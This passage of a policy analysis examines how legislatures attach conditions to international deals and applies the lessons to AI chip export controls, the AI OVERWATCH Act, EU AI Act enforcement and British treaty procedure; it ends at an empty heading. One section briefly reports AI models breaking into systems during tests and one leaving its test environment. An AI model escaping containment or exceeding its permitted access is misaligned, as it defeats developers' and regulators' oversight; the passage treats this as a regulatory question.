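The Jackson–Vanik amendment probably gave Moscow a reason to let people emigrate when it wanted American trade, but it did nothing when relations were too bad for trade to matter. Defenders point out that emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted trade benefits, as in 1978–79 and 1989–91. But only about 1,000 Jews a year got out in the mid-1980s, when the same law was in force. Mikhail Gorbachev was also loosening Soviet controls of many kinds by 1990, which may partly explain the later rise.

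It's not certain that the emigration condition caused the cancellation. A separate law limited new American export credits to $300 million over four years, while Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion. JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due* reported a letter in which more than 100 Soviet Jews blamed this limit. If they were right, Soviet leaders cancelled because Congress, while asking more of them, had limited the credits to less than 1% of what they wanted.

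Publicity made matters worse. At the White House in October 1974, Jackson named 60,000 emigrants a year as a benchmark. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any such figure in a letter to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state. China might react the same way if senators announced how many Chinese models had to pass an American test.

Congress also kept the amendment in force for Russia until 2012, although American presidents had found Russia in full compliance since 1994. A foreign government that changed its AI laws to get chips would want better terms, such as a statute that ended the restriction automatically once the government had met the conditions.

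### Shrimp, turtles and "comparable" laws

Sea turtles drown when shrimp nets trap them. The United States required its own shrimp boats to use turtle excluder devices, metal grids with an escape hatch that lets most turtles out. Congress then restricted imports in 1989, through Section 609 of that year's spending law for the State Department and other agencies. The section bars shrimp from countries where fishing harms turtles, unless the executive certifies each year that the country protects turtles about as well as the United States does or that its fishing poses no threat to them.

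This is the closest parallel to S. 4214, the Sanders bill that would deny AI chips to countries without "comparable" safety laws. Both make trade depend on what another country requires of its own industry.

Section 609 has no general waiver. The State Department at first enforced it against only 14 countries in and around the Caribbean, but environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 a federal trade court ordered the department to apply it worldwide from May 1996. A commerce secretary who interpreted "comparable" loosely to allow chip sales could face a similar lawsuit, though the plaintiffs would have to show that the sales had harmed them.

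India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the law to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 its highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, accepted that a country could tie access to its market to conservation abroad. The exception it relied on, for conserving natural resources that can run out, applies only if the country also restricts its own producers, which the United States did. But the tribunal found that American officials had applied the law in an arbitrary and discriminatory way:

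- They required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever the conditions in their waters.
- They refused shrimp that boats had caught with the devices if it came from an uncertified country.
- They gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt and the four complainants about four months.
- They negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants.
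- They gave rejected countries no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

Congress did not have to amend the statute. In 1999 the State Department revised its guidelines so that it would accept any programme of comparable effectiveness, explain its decisions, and admit shrimp caught with the devices even from uncertified countries. It also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia challenged the law again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. American officials had to keep negotiating in good faith, but they did not need to reach an agreement before restricting imports.

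The State Department still enforces the condition. It withdrew Mexico's certification in April 2021 because of poor compliance and restored it that October after Mexico improved its enforcement.

A chip law could copy the revised guidelines by requiring that a country's tests catch dangerous models as reliably as American tests do, without requiring the same kind of agency. It could also let a laboratory that had passed an approved audit buy chips even if its government had no AI law, just as the revised guidelines let in individual shipments of shrimp. The law's weakest point would be that the United States has no federal law that makes its own developers test their models, whereas in the shrimp dispute it could show the WTO that its own boats used the devices.

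A WTO case would be a modest threat to such a law. WTO rules restrict export bans as well as import bans, but the United States would probably invoke the national security exception, and it maintains that no tribunal may review its use of that exception. The Appellate Body has also lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the losing side can block a ruling by appealing it. The 1998 ruling is more useful as a list of practices that other governments consider unfair.

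The economics also differ, because an import ban keeps foreign sellers out of a very rich market, while an export ban costs American companies sales, and the buyer may turn to Chinese chips.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In May 2015, two months before negotiators finished the Iran nuclear deal, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act covered any nuclear agreement with Iran, whatever its form, so President Obama could not avoid it by making the deal non-binding. He had to submit the full text to Congress within five days. During the review, which took 60 days that summer, he could not lift sanctions that Congress had imposed, and he had no power to waive the delay.

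But the act set no minimum terms for the deal. To block the deal, opponents needed 60 senators to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, and then two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. They got 58 on the first vote, so 42 senators were enough to preserve the deal, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 votes in favor.

Under the act, the president was also to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that lifting sanctions was still justified. President Trump certified this twice in 2017, then refused in October. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions under fast-track procedures that ruled out a filibuster, but it did not restore them. Trump left the deal on his own in May 2018, although the Arms Control Association notes that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits about a year later, and in 2021 it suspended the Additional Protocol.

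The review act did not restrict withdrawal from the deal. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. Iran made the deal anyway, and the next president did withdraw. Chinese officials have presumably noticed, and may want chips or other benefits early in an AI deal, before a newly elected American president can end it.

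A similar review act for AI would close a gap because it could cover non-binding understandings, such as those Trump and Xi Jinping reached in 2026. It would need an equivalent of the sanctions delay, or officials could carry out their side of a deal while Congress was still reviewing it. The Iran review act is still in force and may soon matter again. *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (CBS News, June 2026) reported that Trump was promoting a framework agreement with Tehran to end the war. Any nuclear terms in that agreement would have to go to Congress.

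### Fast-track trade deals and the emergency tariffs

A foreign government is reluctant to make its best offer if Congress might rewrite the deal afterwards. Congress addressed this problem in trade through fast-track authority, under which it set objectives for negotiators and in return promised a yes-or-no vote with no amendments and no filibuster. The United States made 16 comprehensive free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020, and Congress approved 15 of them under fast-track authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

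The House could delay the final vote, which the president could not waive. In 2008 President Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia against the wishes of the House's Democratic leaders, and the House suspended the deadline for voting. Congress approved the agreement only in 2011, after Colombia promised to protect trade unionists better.

House Democrats used similar leverage in 2019 over the new trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which the three governments had signed a year earlier. They won stronger enforcement of labour rights, Mexico and Canada accepted the changes, and the House approved the revised agreement by 385 to 41. Both countries depend heavily on the American market, so they had good reason to accept new demands. China would be much freer to refuse if Congress reopened a signed AI agreement.

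Fast-track authority expired in July 2021, and presidents have since made trade deals without it. In 2025 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to put tariffs on imports from almost every country, then offered lower rates to governments that made concessions. Congress had set no aims for these talks and did not vote on the results.

On 20 February 2026, in Learning Resources v. Trump, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the 1977 act does not authorise tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives the separate power to tax to Congress. Trump ended the tariffs the same day.

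The ruling removed the threat behind many of the deals, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Copy of Supreme Court Tariff Decision & Second Term U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), though it did not cancel them. A government that had opened its market to avoid a 30% tariff now had to ask whether Trump could impose one in some other way. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that he brought in replacement tariffs within hours under another law, which caps them at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Thomson Reuters describes the other tariff powers as slower and more constrained.

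The United States could lose its leverage in an AI deal in the same way. Suppose Malaysia agreed to require safety tests because the United States had threatened to use the November 2026 rule on remote access against Malaysian data centres. If a court then decided that renting out computing power is not an export, Malaysia would have much less reason to keep its promise. Congress could prevent this by passing a clear statute before officials made the threat. The government's power over chip sales is much better established.

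### Before, during or after the talks

| Case | When Congress acted | Could the president waive the condition? | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 123's nine conditions | Before the talks | Yes, but both houses then had to approve the agreement | Partners accepted them; India got a special law |
| Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia | Before the agreement | Yes, with a report | Held out and got an agreement without it |
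| Nuclear exports to China | After signature | No, but the president judged whether China had met it | Gave assurances more than ten years later |
| Jackson-Vanik | After signature | Yes, for a year at a time | The Soviet Union cancelled the trade agreement |
| Section 609 | Before most of the talks | No | Some countries adopted the devices; four complained to the WTO |
| Iran review act | During the talks | No, but it only delayed the deal | Iran made the deal and complied until after the US withdrawal |
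| Fast-track trade deals | Before the talks, with a vote at the end | No | Signed, and sometimes accepted late changes |
| Emergency tariff deals | Congress set no conditions | Not applicable | Made concessions, then saw the tariffs struck down |

Conditions set before talks have the best record here. The other government knows them from the start, and the president can't promise to ignore them. But Congress has to guess what will matter. A statute in 2022 might have required every foreign laboratory to filter offensive chatbot output and not covered AI agents that break into other companies' servers. Section 609 survived a bad first version because its wording was loose enough for officials to fix the details.

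Acting during the talks lets Congress respond to what negotiators are discussing. Congress passed the Iran act at that stage, but used it to secure a review rather than to set terms. If legislators want to change an AI agreement, they need to state their minimum terms while the other side can still ask for something in return.

When legislatures have added conditions after an agreement was signed, the result has depended on how much the other side still wanted the deal. Mexico and Canada accepted new terms within a year, China took more than a decade, and the Soviet Union withdrew. When Congress tightened the Atomic Energy Act in 1978, it also wanted agreements already in force to be renegotiated. The Europeans did not sign a new one until 1995, and until then presidents used yearly extensions to let exports continue.

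This comparison probably makes early conditions look more effective than they are. Congress tends to intervene late when it already distrusts a deal, and such deals might have gone badly anyway. Many of the countries with section 123 agreements were also friendly to the United States and had accepted international inspections for other reasons. An AI agreement with China would start with far less trust, so China might reject even a condition that Congress set years in advance, as the Soviet Union rejected Jackson's.

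## Can Congress control a president's decisions on chip exports to China?

Congress can decide by statute which AI chips American companies may sell to China. Stopping one sale that a president wants to approve is much harder, because the president can veto the resolution that would block it. This difference mattered in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip that export rules had blocked.

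### The H200 decision

In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the export limits. It reversed the ban in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China. In December he allowed sales of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful by the measure export officials use, and raised the government's share to 25%.

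Khawam (2026) points out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the United States had long held that security controls on exports were not negotiable. The administration now treated them as a tool of trade policy.

A January 2026 rule required officials to judge applications to export H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. It capped sales to China at half the number of each chip sold in the United States. Khawam calculates that the cap would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

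By 11 May the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. If Tencent's chips were all H200s running together at half their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days. But none of the licensed chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. Beijing had told its technology companies to pause their orders, which some analysts saw as a negotiating tactic.

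### Is the government's share an export tax?

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously applied this ban to a harbour charge on exported cargo. The charge depended on the cargo's value, not on how much the exporter used the port, so the Court rejected the government's claim that it was a fee for using ports. A 25% share of a chip's price is vulnerable for the same reason. The 2018 export control law also forbids officials to charge a fee in connection with a licence application.

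The administration responded by collecting the money as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, before they go on to China. Congress has let presidents restrict imports on national security grounds, and the Supreme Court's February ruling against the emergency tariffs did not affect that power. But the tariff exempts chips for use in American data centres, so a challenger could argue that it is really a tax on sending chips to China.

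A court may never decide the question. Nvidia would pay the tariff and so could sue most easily, but it also needs the licences.

The charge, whose rate Congress did not set, gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. At $30,000 a chip, the charge on 880,000 chips would raise $6.6 billion. An official who refused a licence because the buyer worked with the Chinese army would give up the revenue from that sale.

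### Three bills

Before the H200 decision, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had tried to restrict sales. Their GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the compromise text they published on 7 December, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

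The SAFE CHIPS Act, from Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons, would have taken the decision away from the president for 30 months by freezing the existing restrictions. The senators introduced the bill in the same month as the H200 decision, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) has advanced furthest. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, and the committee approved it in January by 42 votes to 2. Mast modelled it on Congress's reviews of arms sales. The bill would require the Commerce Department to send two committees every proposed licence for an advanced chip at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could use that time to block the sale by joint resolution.

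The committee added a flat ban on any data centre chip with a "total processing performance" of 21,000 or more. That threshold falls between the H200, at about 15,800, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, at about 36,000. The ban also covers weaker chips, down to 4,800 and in some cases lower, if a company first marketed them after 1 January 2026. Nvidia could therefore keep applying to sell the H200, but it could not design another chip to fall just under the threshold, as it did with the H20.

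The Senate version would give Congress much less control over the president. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Warren introduced in April, keeps the ban and the 30-day wait but has no joint resolution. Congress would learn about an H200 sale a month early but would have no special procedure for stopping it.

| Bill | Main rule | Could Congress block a single sale? | Status in early December 2026 |
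|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers come first | No | Passed the Senate in 2025, then dropped |
| SAFE CHIPS Act | Existing limits stay for 30 months | No | Not passed |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House | Ban on the best chips; 30-day review of others | Yes, by joint resolution | Approved in committee |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate | Ban on the best chips; 30-day notice for others | Only by ordinary legislation | A revised version is due to go into the defence bill |

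### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Banks got a revised version into the Senate's defence bill in July. It shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news item reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The summary in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists several things the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress before licensing weaker chips, but it doesn't mention a vote to block a licence.

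*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House's defence bill had no comparable provisions. Negotiators therefore had to settle the matter, and they did so during a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American officials were investigating for export violations. People who spoke to Eastland said that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December and that the text had changed little.

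Accounts of the unreleased final text conflict. Eastland reports a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft with a permanent ban. An 18-month ban that began this month would end in June 2028, leaving Trump seven months in office to approve Blackwell sales without asking Congress.

Trump could veto the defence bill to save chip sales, but he would have to reject everything else in it too. When he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, the House voted 322 to 87 to override him and the Senate voted 81 to 13. He has less reason to object this time, because he has often said that China should not get Blackwells. The White House supplied some of the AI OVERWATCH Act's language on remote access to chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026),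 though in November the administration had still not endorsed the bills.

### What INS v. Chadha changed

Congress once had a stronger way to control individual decisions. When it gave the executive a power by statute, it could keep the right to cancel particular uses of that power, sometimes by a vote of one house, and the president could not veto the cancellation.

The Supreme Court ended this in INS v. Chadha (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives overruled the judge by passing a resolution, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House could not do this. A vote that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so both houses must pass it and then present it to the president.

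The arms export law of 1976 let Congress block a sale by majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature. After Chadha, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if everyone votes, 146 representatives or 34 senators can sustain it. In the Congress that meets in January, Trump could lose ten of the 44 Republican senators and still have enough votes to sustain a veto.

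The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also give Congress very little time to block a sale. If the Commerce Department notified the committees on 1 February 2027 of a licence to sell Tencent 100,000 H200s, a joint resolution blocking it would have to become law before 3 March. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the resolution reached Trump on 16 February, he could wait until 27 February to veto it, leaving both houses three days to override him. Congress could still pass an ordinary law later, but it could not recall chips that had already reached China.

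### Fifty years of arms sales

Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to disapprove arms sales, and that none has blocked a sale. The closest attempt came in 1986, when President Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution, and 66 senators voted to override him, one short of the two-thirds required. Before Chadha, the first two votes would have stopped the sale.

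In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to push through arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both houses of Congress passed three resolutions to block the sales. He vetoed all three, and no attempt to override a veto got more than 46 votes in the Senate.

Congress has more influence than these defeats suggest. Reagan dropped Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the Saudi package before the final vote because senators feared that terrorists would get them. More often, members get changes in private. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and if a chair or senior minority member objects, the department generally delays the notice until they have resolved the objection.

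This custom has no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration ignored a committee's hold and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips while the administration opposes the policy behind the bill. That may be too pessimistic now that the White House has helped write part of the bill. Under the Senate's rules for arms sales, a single senator can force a vote, and filibusters aren't allowed. The House bill would apply those rules to chips. Without them, a resolution against an H200 sale would need the usual 60 votes to end debate.

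### If silence blocked the sale

Congress could reverse the default by banning a class of exports unless it approves them by statute. This is constitutional under Chadha, since both houses would vote on the approval and the president would sign it. In 1984 Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, suggested this kind of replacement for the legislative veto, and the rule for nuclear agreements that need a waiver works the same way.

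| | Sale proceeds unless Congress blocks it | Sale needs Congress's approval |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The sale goes ahead | The sale is blocked |
| Votes needed to stop a determined president | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Votes Trump would need in the next Congress | 34 senators, all of whom could be Republicans | Every Republican, up to 45 Democratic representatives and about six Democratic senators |

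The last row assumes that everyone votes, that the approval cannot be filibustered, and that the vice-president breaks a tie in the Senate.

Requiring Congress to approve individual licences would be unworkable. The Commerce Department cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, and Congress would not find time for two dozen votes. It could instead vote once a year on a total, such as 200,000 H200s, and let officials choose among buyers within that limit. A guaranteed vote within 60 days would prevent congressional leaders from blocking a request by ignoring it.

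The rule would also help Trump refuse weak terms from Xi Jinping, such as soybean purchases alone, but it would give Xi less reason to make concessions for chips that Congress might refuse to release.

### Who should decide?

The sponsors mainly fear that a president will trade away a military advantage for money or an unrelated concession, and they have a good example in the H20 reversal. Mast compares AI chips to weapons and says that Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, would use the chips against the United States. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for a hawkish foreign policy, also argue that American firms should not have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce computing power.

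David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, endorsed a post saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). He argues that selling chips to Chinese companies gives Washington leverage by making them depend on American technology, while a ban pushes them towards Huawei. Critics at Brookings objected to the GAIN AI Act on similar grounds, saying that it would impose costs on American firms and reduce flexibility.

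The opponents' best historical evidence comes from satellites. In 1998 Congress reclassified commercial satellites as munitions to keep American technology from China's rocket programme. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman who voted for the change, argues that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising the fact. Congress did not let presidents relax the rule until the end of 2012. The same article reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

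The satellite case is a good reason to put an expiry date on any ban, but a weaker reason to sell H200s. European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, while Chinese factories still can't make enough advanced chips to meet demand at home. Huawei's sales also grew while the US government had licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s and the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying them. China seems to want its own chip industry whatever the United States sells.

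Some critics also say Congress would intrude on the president's control of foreign affairs. This is the weakest objection, because Congress has power over foreign commerce and used it to pass the statutes that let presidents control exports. Congress has banned particular exports before, including weapons for states that sponsor terrorism.

Khawam would prefer notice and review to a ban, even for the best chips, because a president can quietly withdraw a proposal that Congress dislikes, while a ban can outlast its purpose. But if a president is determined to sell, review only delays the sale by a month. A ban that expires after 18 months or two years blocks sales until then and avoids most of the rigidity of a permanent ban.

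### What the bills ask about the buyer

None of the three bills asks how safely the buyer develops AI. GAIN AI was about who gets chips first, and SAFE CHIPS about which chips China may have. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced in the House, officials would have to certify three things before licensing a sale:

- The licence has enforceable safeguards to ensure that the buyer does not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities.
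- The sale will not leave American customers short of chips.
- The sale will not reduce the American lead in total computing power.

Tencent could meet all of these requirements without ever testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The Senate text also requires a certification that the sale will not harm national security. An official could interpret that to cover dangerous models but would not have to.

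The bill would also let "trusted" American cloud companies send chips to most other countries without the usual licence if they guarded the chips well, kept at least half their computing power in the United States and met limits on foreign ownership. The Senate version adds checks on customers' identity, but again, neither version would require the companies to ask whether a customer has a safety plan for the model it is training.

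Officials can also easily interpret the certifications to suit the decision they want. Any large sale adds to China's computing power, so an official could refuse nearly all large sales on the third ground or dismiss the effect as too small to count.

Congress could add a fourth certification, that independent evaluators have tested the buyer's most capable models and found adequate safeguards. Checking this in China would be difficult, but perhaps no harder than checking what the bill already demands. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, doubt that anyone can verify the January rule's promises about military use, because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Some models would be easier to check because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. CAISI could test those models in Washington without asking permission, but it could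 not test models that developers kept for internal use.

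## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China divide these powers?

The European Union has the strictest procedure of the three, because the bodies that passed its AI law must also approve any treaty on the same subject. British ministers can ratify a treaty without winning a vote, but only Parliament can change the law to match it. In China the Communist Party controls both ratification and legislation, so other governments learn little from a treaty's approval there.

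### What the EU can enforce since August 2026

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, adopted it in June 2024. The Commission's AI Office now enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers don't need approval to release a model. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers who ignored them for the first year. For models already on sale when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

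Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum for a year-long violation is $365 million.

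Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses can be fined. The article sets no time limit, unlike section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. Before requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. A recall is more severe, but the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts would probably insist on good evidence anyway, but a recall would normally stay in force while the developer's case was heard.

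The EU amended the AI Act a few days before enforcement began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. They did not change the timetable for frontier models.

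### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August. Some requests covered security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

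OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their models' break-ins during tests that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The companies may not have broken the AI Act, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, in Italian).

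The Commission's reading would close an obvious gap, but it would awkwardly leave developers with no duty to contain a model until containment failed. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the article makes developers assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That argument is easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, than about the prototype it never released. If the courts rejected both arguments, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to cover internal testing.

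Few officials are available for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people at the AI Office work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 should be supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission also calls informal talks its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

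### How the EU makes an agreement

Suppose the United States offered to cut its steel tariffs if the EU accepted CAISI's tests in place of the evaluations in the AI Act. Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) lays down the steps:

1. The Commission recommends talks, and the Council decides whether to authorise them. The Council can give the Commission instructions and appoint a committee that it must consult.
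2. The Commission negotiates and keeps Parliament informed throughout.
3. The Council authorises the signature.
4. Parliament approves or rejects the text. It cannot amend it.
5. The Council concludes the agreement, which then binds the EU and its member states.

On most subjects the Council acts by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so one government could not block the deal. Parliament must also consent to agreements in any field where it legislates together with the Council, as it did on the AI Act. An agreement that weakened the Act would therefore need approval from both bodies that passed it.

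Parliament does sometimes reject agreements. In February 2010 it voted 378 to 196 against one that gave American investigators access to European bank-transfer data. Negotiators added safeguards, and Parliament approved a new version that July. In this case at least, the threat of a second rejection helped the EU get better terms. The Court of Justice can also stop an agreement before it takes effect, as it did in 2017 with one that would have sent airline passenger data to Canada.

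Unlike an American president, the European Commission needs another institution's approval to make even a non-binding deal with a foreign government. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it. The European Parliament has no vote on non-binding texts, so it could not block a deal of this kind with the United States or China.

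Article 218 doesn't mention withdrawal. In May 2024, after Parliament had consented, the Council decided that the EU would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. If the EU treated an AI agreement the same way, a new Commission president could not abandon it alone.

### Can Washington bargain over the AI Act?

In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered the EU a deal on the 50% American steel and aluminium tariffs if it changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, refused, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Eleven days later the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has said that the AI Act is not part of trade negotiations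 either, according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*.

The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, was more open to discussion in April 2026. "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk," he told Euronews (2026) after a visit to Washington. Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) adds that the American government was to be involved in implementing the rules.

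The Commission's bargaining power lies in how it implements the Act. Without amending the Act, it could accept weak commitments from a developer, treat American tests as sufficient evidence, or decide not to punish a breach. It could also raise the 10^25 threshold, which it is reviewing, although Parliament or the Council could object within three months. Outsiders would struggle to prove that any of these decisions was a favour to the US government.

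American pressure has shifted towards enforcement too. In July 2026, members of Congress urged President Trump to investigate the EU's laws on platforms and digital competition under Section 301, which allows trade retaliation (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). That month Trump promised an investigation and complained of unfair fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The AI Office still sent its requests to developers a month later. But answering questions is a small burden for a company, so the first big fine or recall will be a better test of the Commission's independence.

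American pressure may have contributed to the delay in the high-risk rules, but many of the technical standards that companies needed were also not ready. The Commission had proposed the delay five days before Lutnick's offer, and the delay did not ease the duties that matter most to OpenAI or Anthropic.

The European Parliament has set conditions on the tariff deal that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached with Trump in July 2025. Under the milder conditions that emerged from later talks, the deal expires in December 2029 and the EU can suspend it if the United States has not carried out its side by the end of 2026, according to Steptoe's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. An AI agreement could include the same two protections.

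### Britain: ratification without a vote

British ministers negotiate and sign treaties under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires them to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, usually five weeks or more, before ratifying it. If neither house objects, they can ratify it.

The House of Commons can object, which starts another 21-day period, and by objecting repeatedly it could in theory block a treaty indefinitely. But the government usually has a majority and controls most of the timetable, so members who oppose a treaty may not get a debate. The Commons did not use this power in the act's first 15 years. The House of Lords can only make ministers explain themselves. In January 2024 it voted 214 to 171 to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, but the government ratified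 it three months later.

A treaty does not change British law unless Parliament passes an act. Suppose Britain and the United States agreed that every frontier developer must give both governments' evaluators 30 days with a model before release. Ministers could ratify that agreement in a couple of months, but Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could still refuse to give the evaluators access. British governments therefore usually pass the necessary legislation before ratifying a treaty. A prime minister with a secure majority can get legislation passed much more reliably than an American president can.

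British ministers can also usually withdraw from a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Leaving the EU was an exception. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled, by eight votes to three, that ministers could not begin leaving without an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that people had in British law. If a minister withdrew from an ordinary AI treaty, the statute implementing it would remain in force, and only Parliament could repeal it.

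The 2010 act does not cover non-binding memoranda, and Britain has relied on these for AI. In April 2024 it signed one with the United States on testing advanced models together. Parliament did not vote on it, and the memorandum gave neither government power over developers.

### The British AI bill

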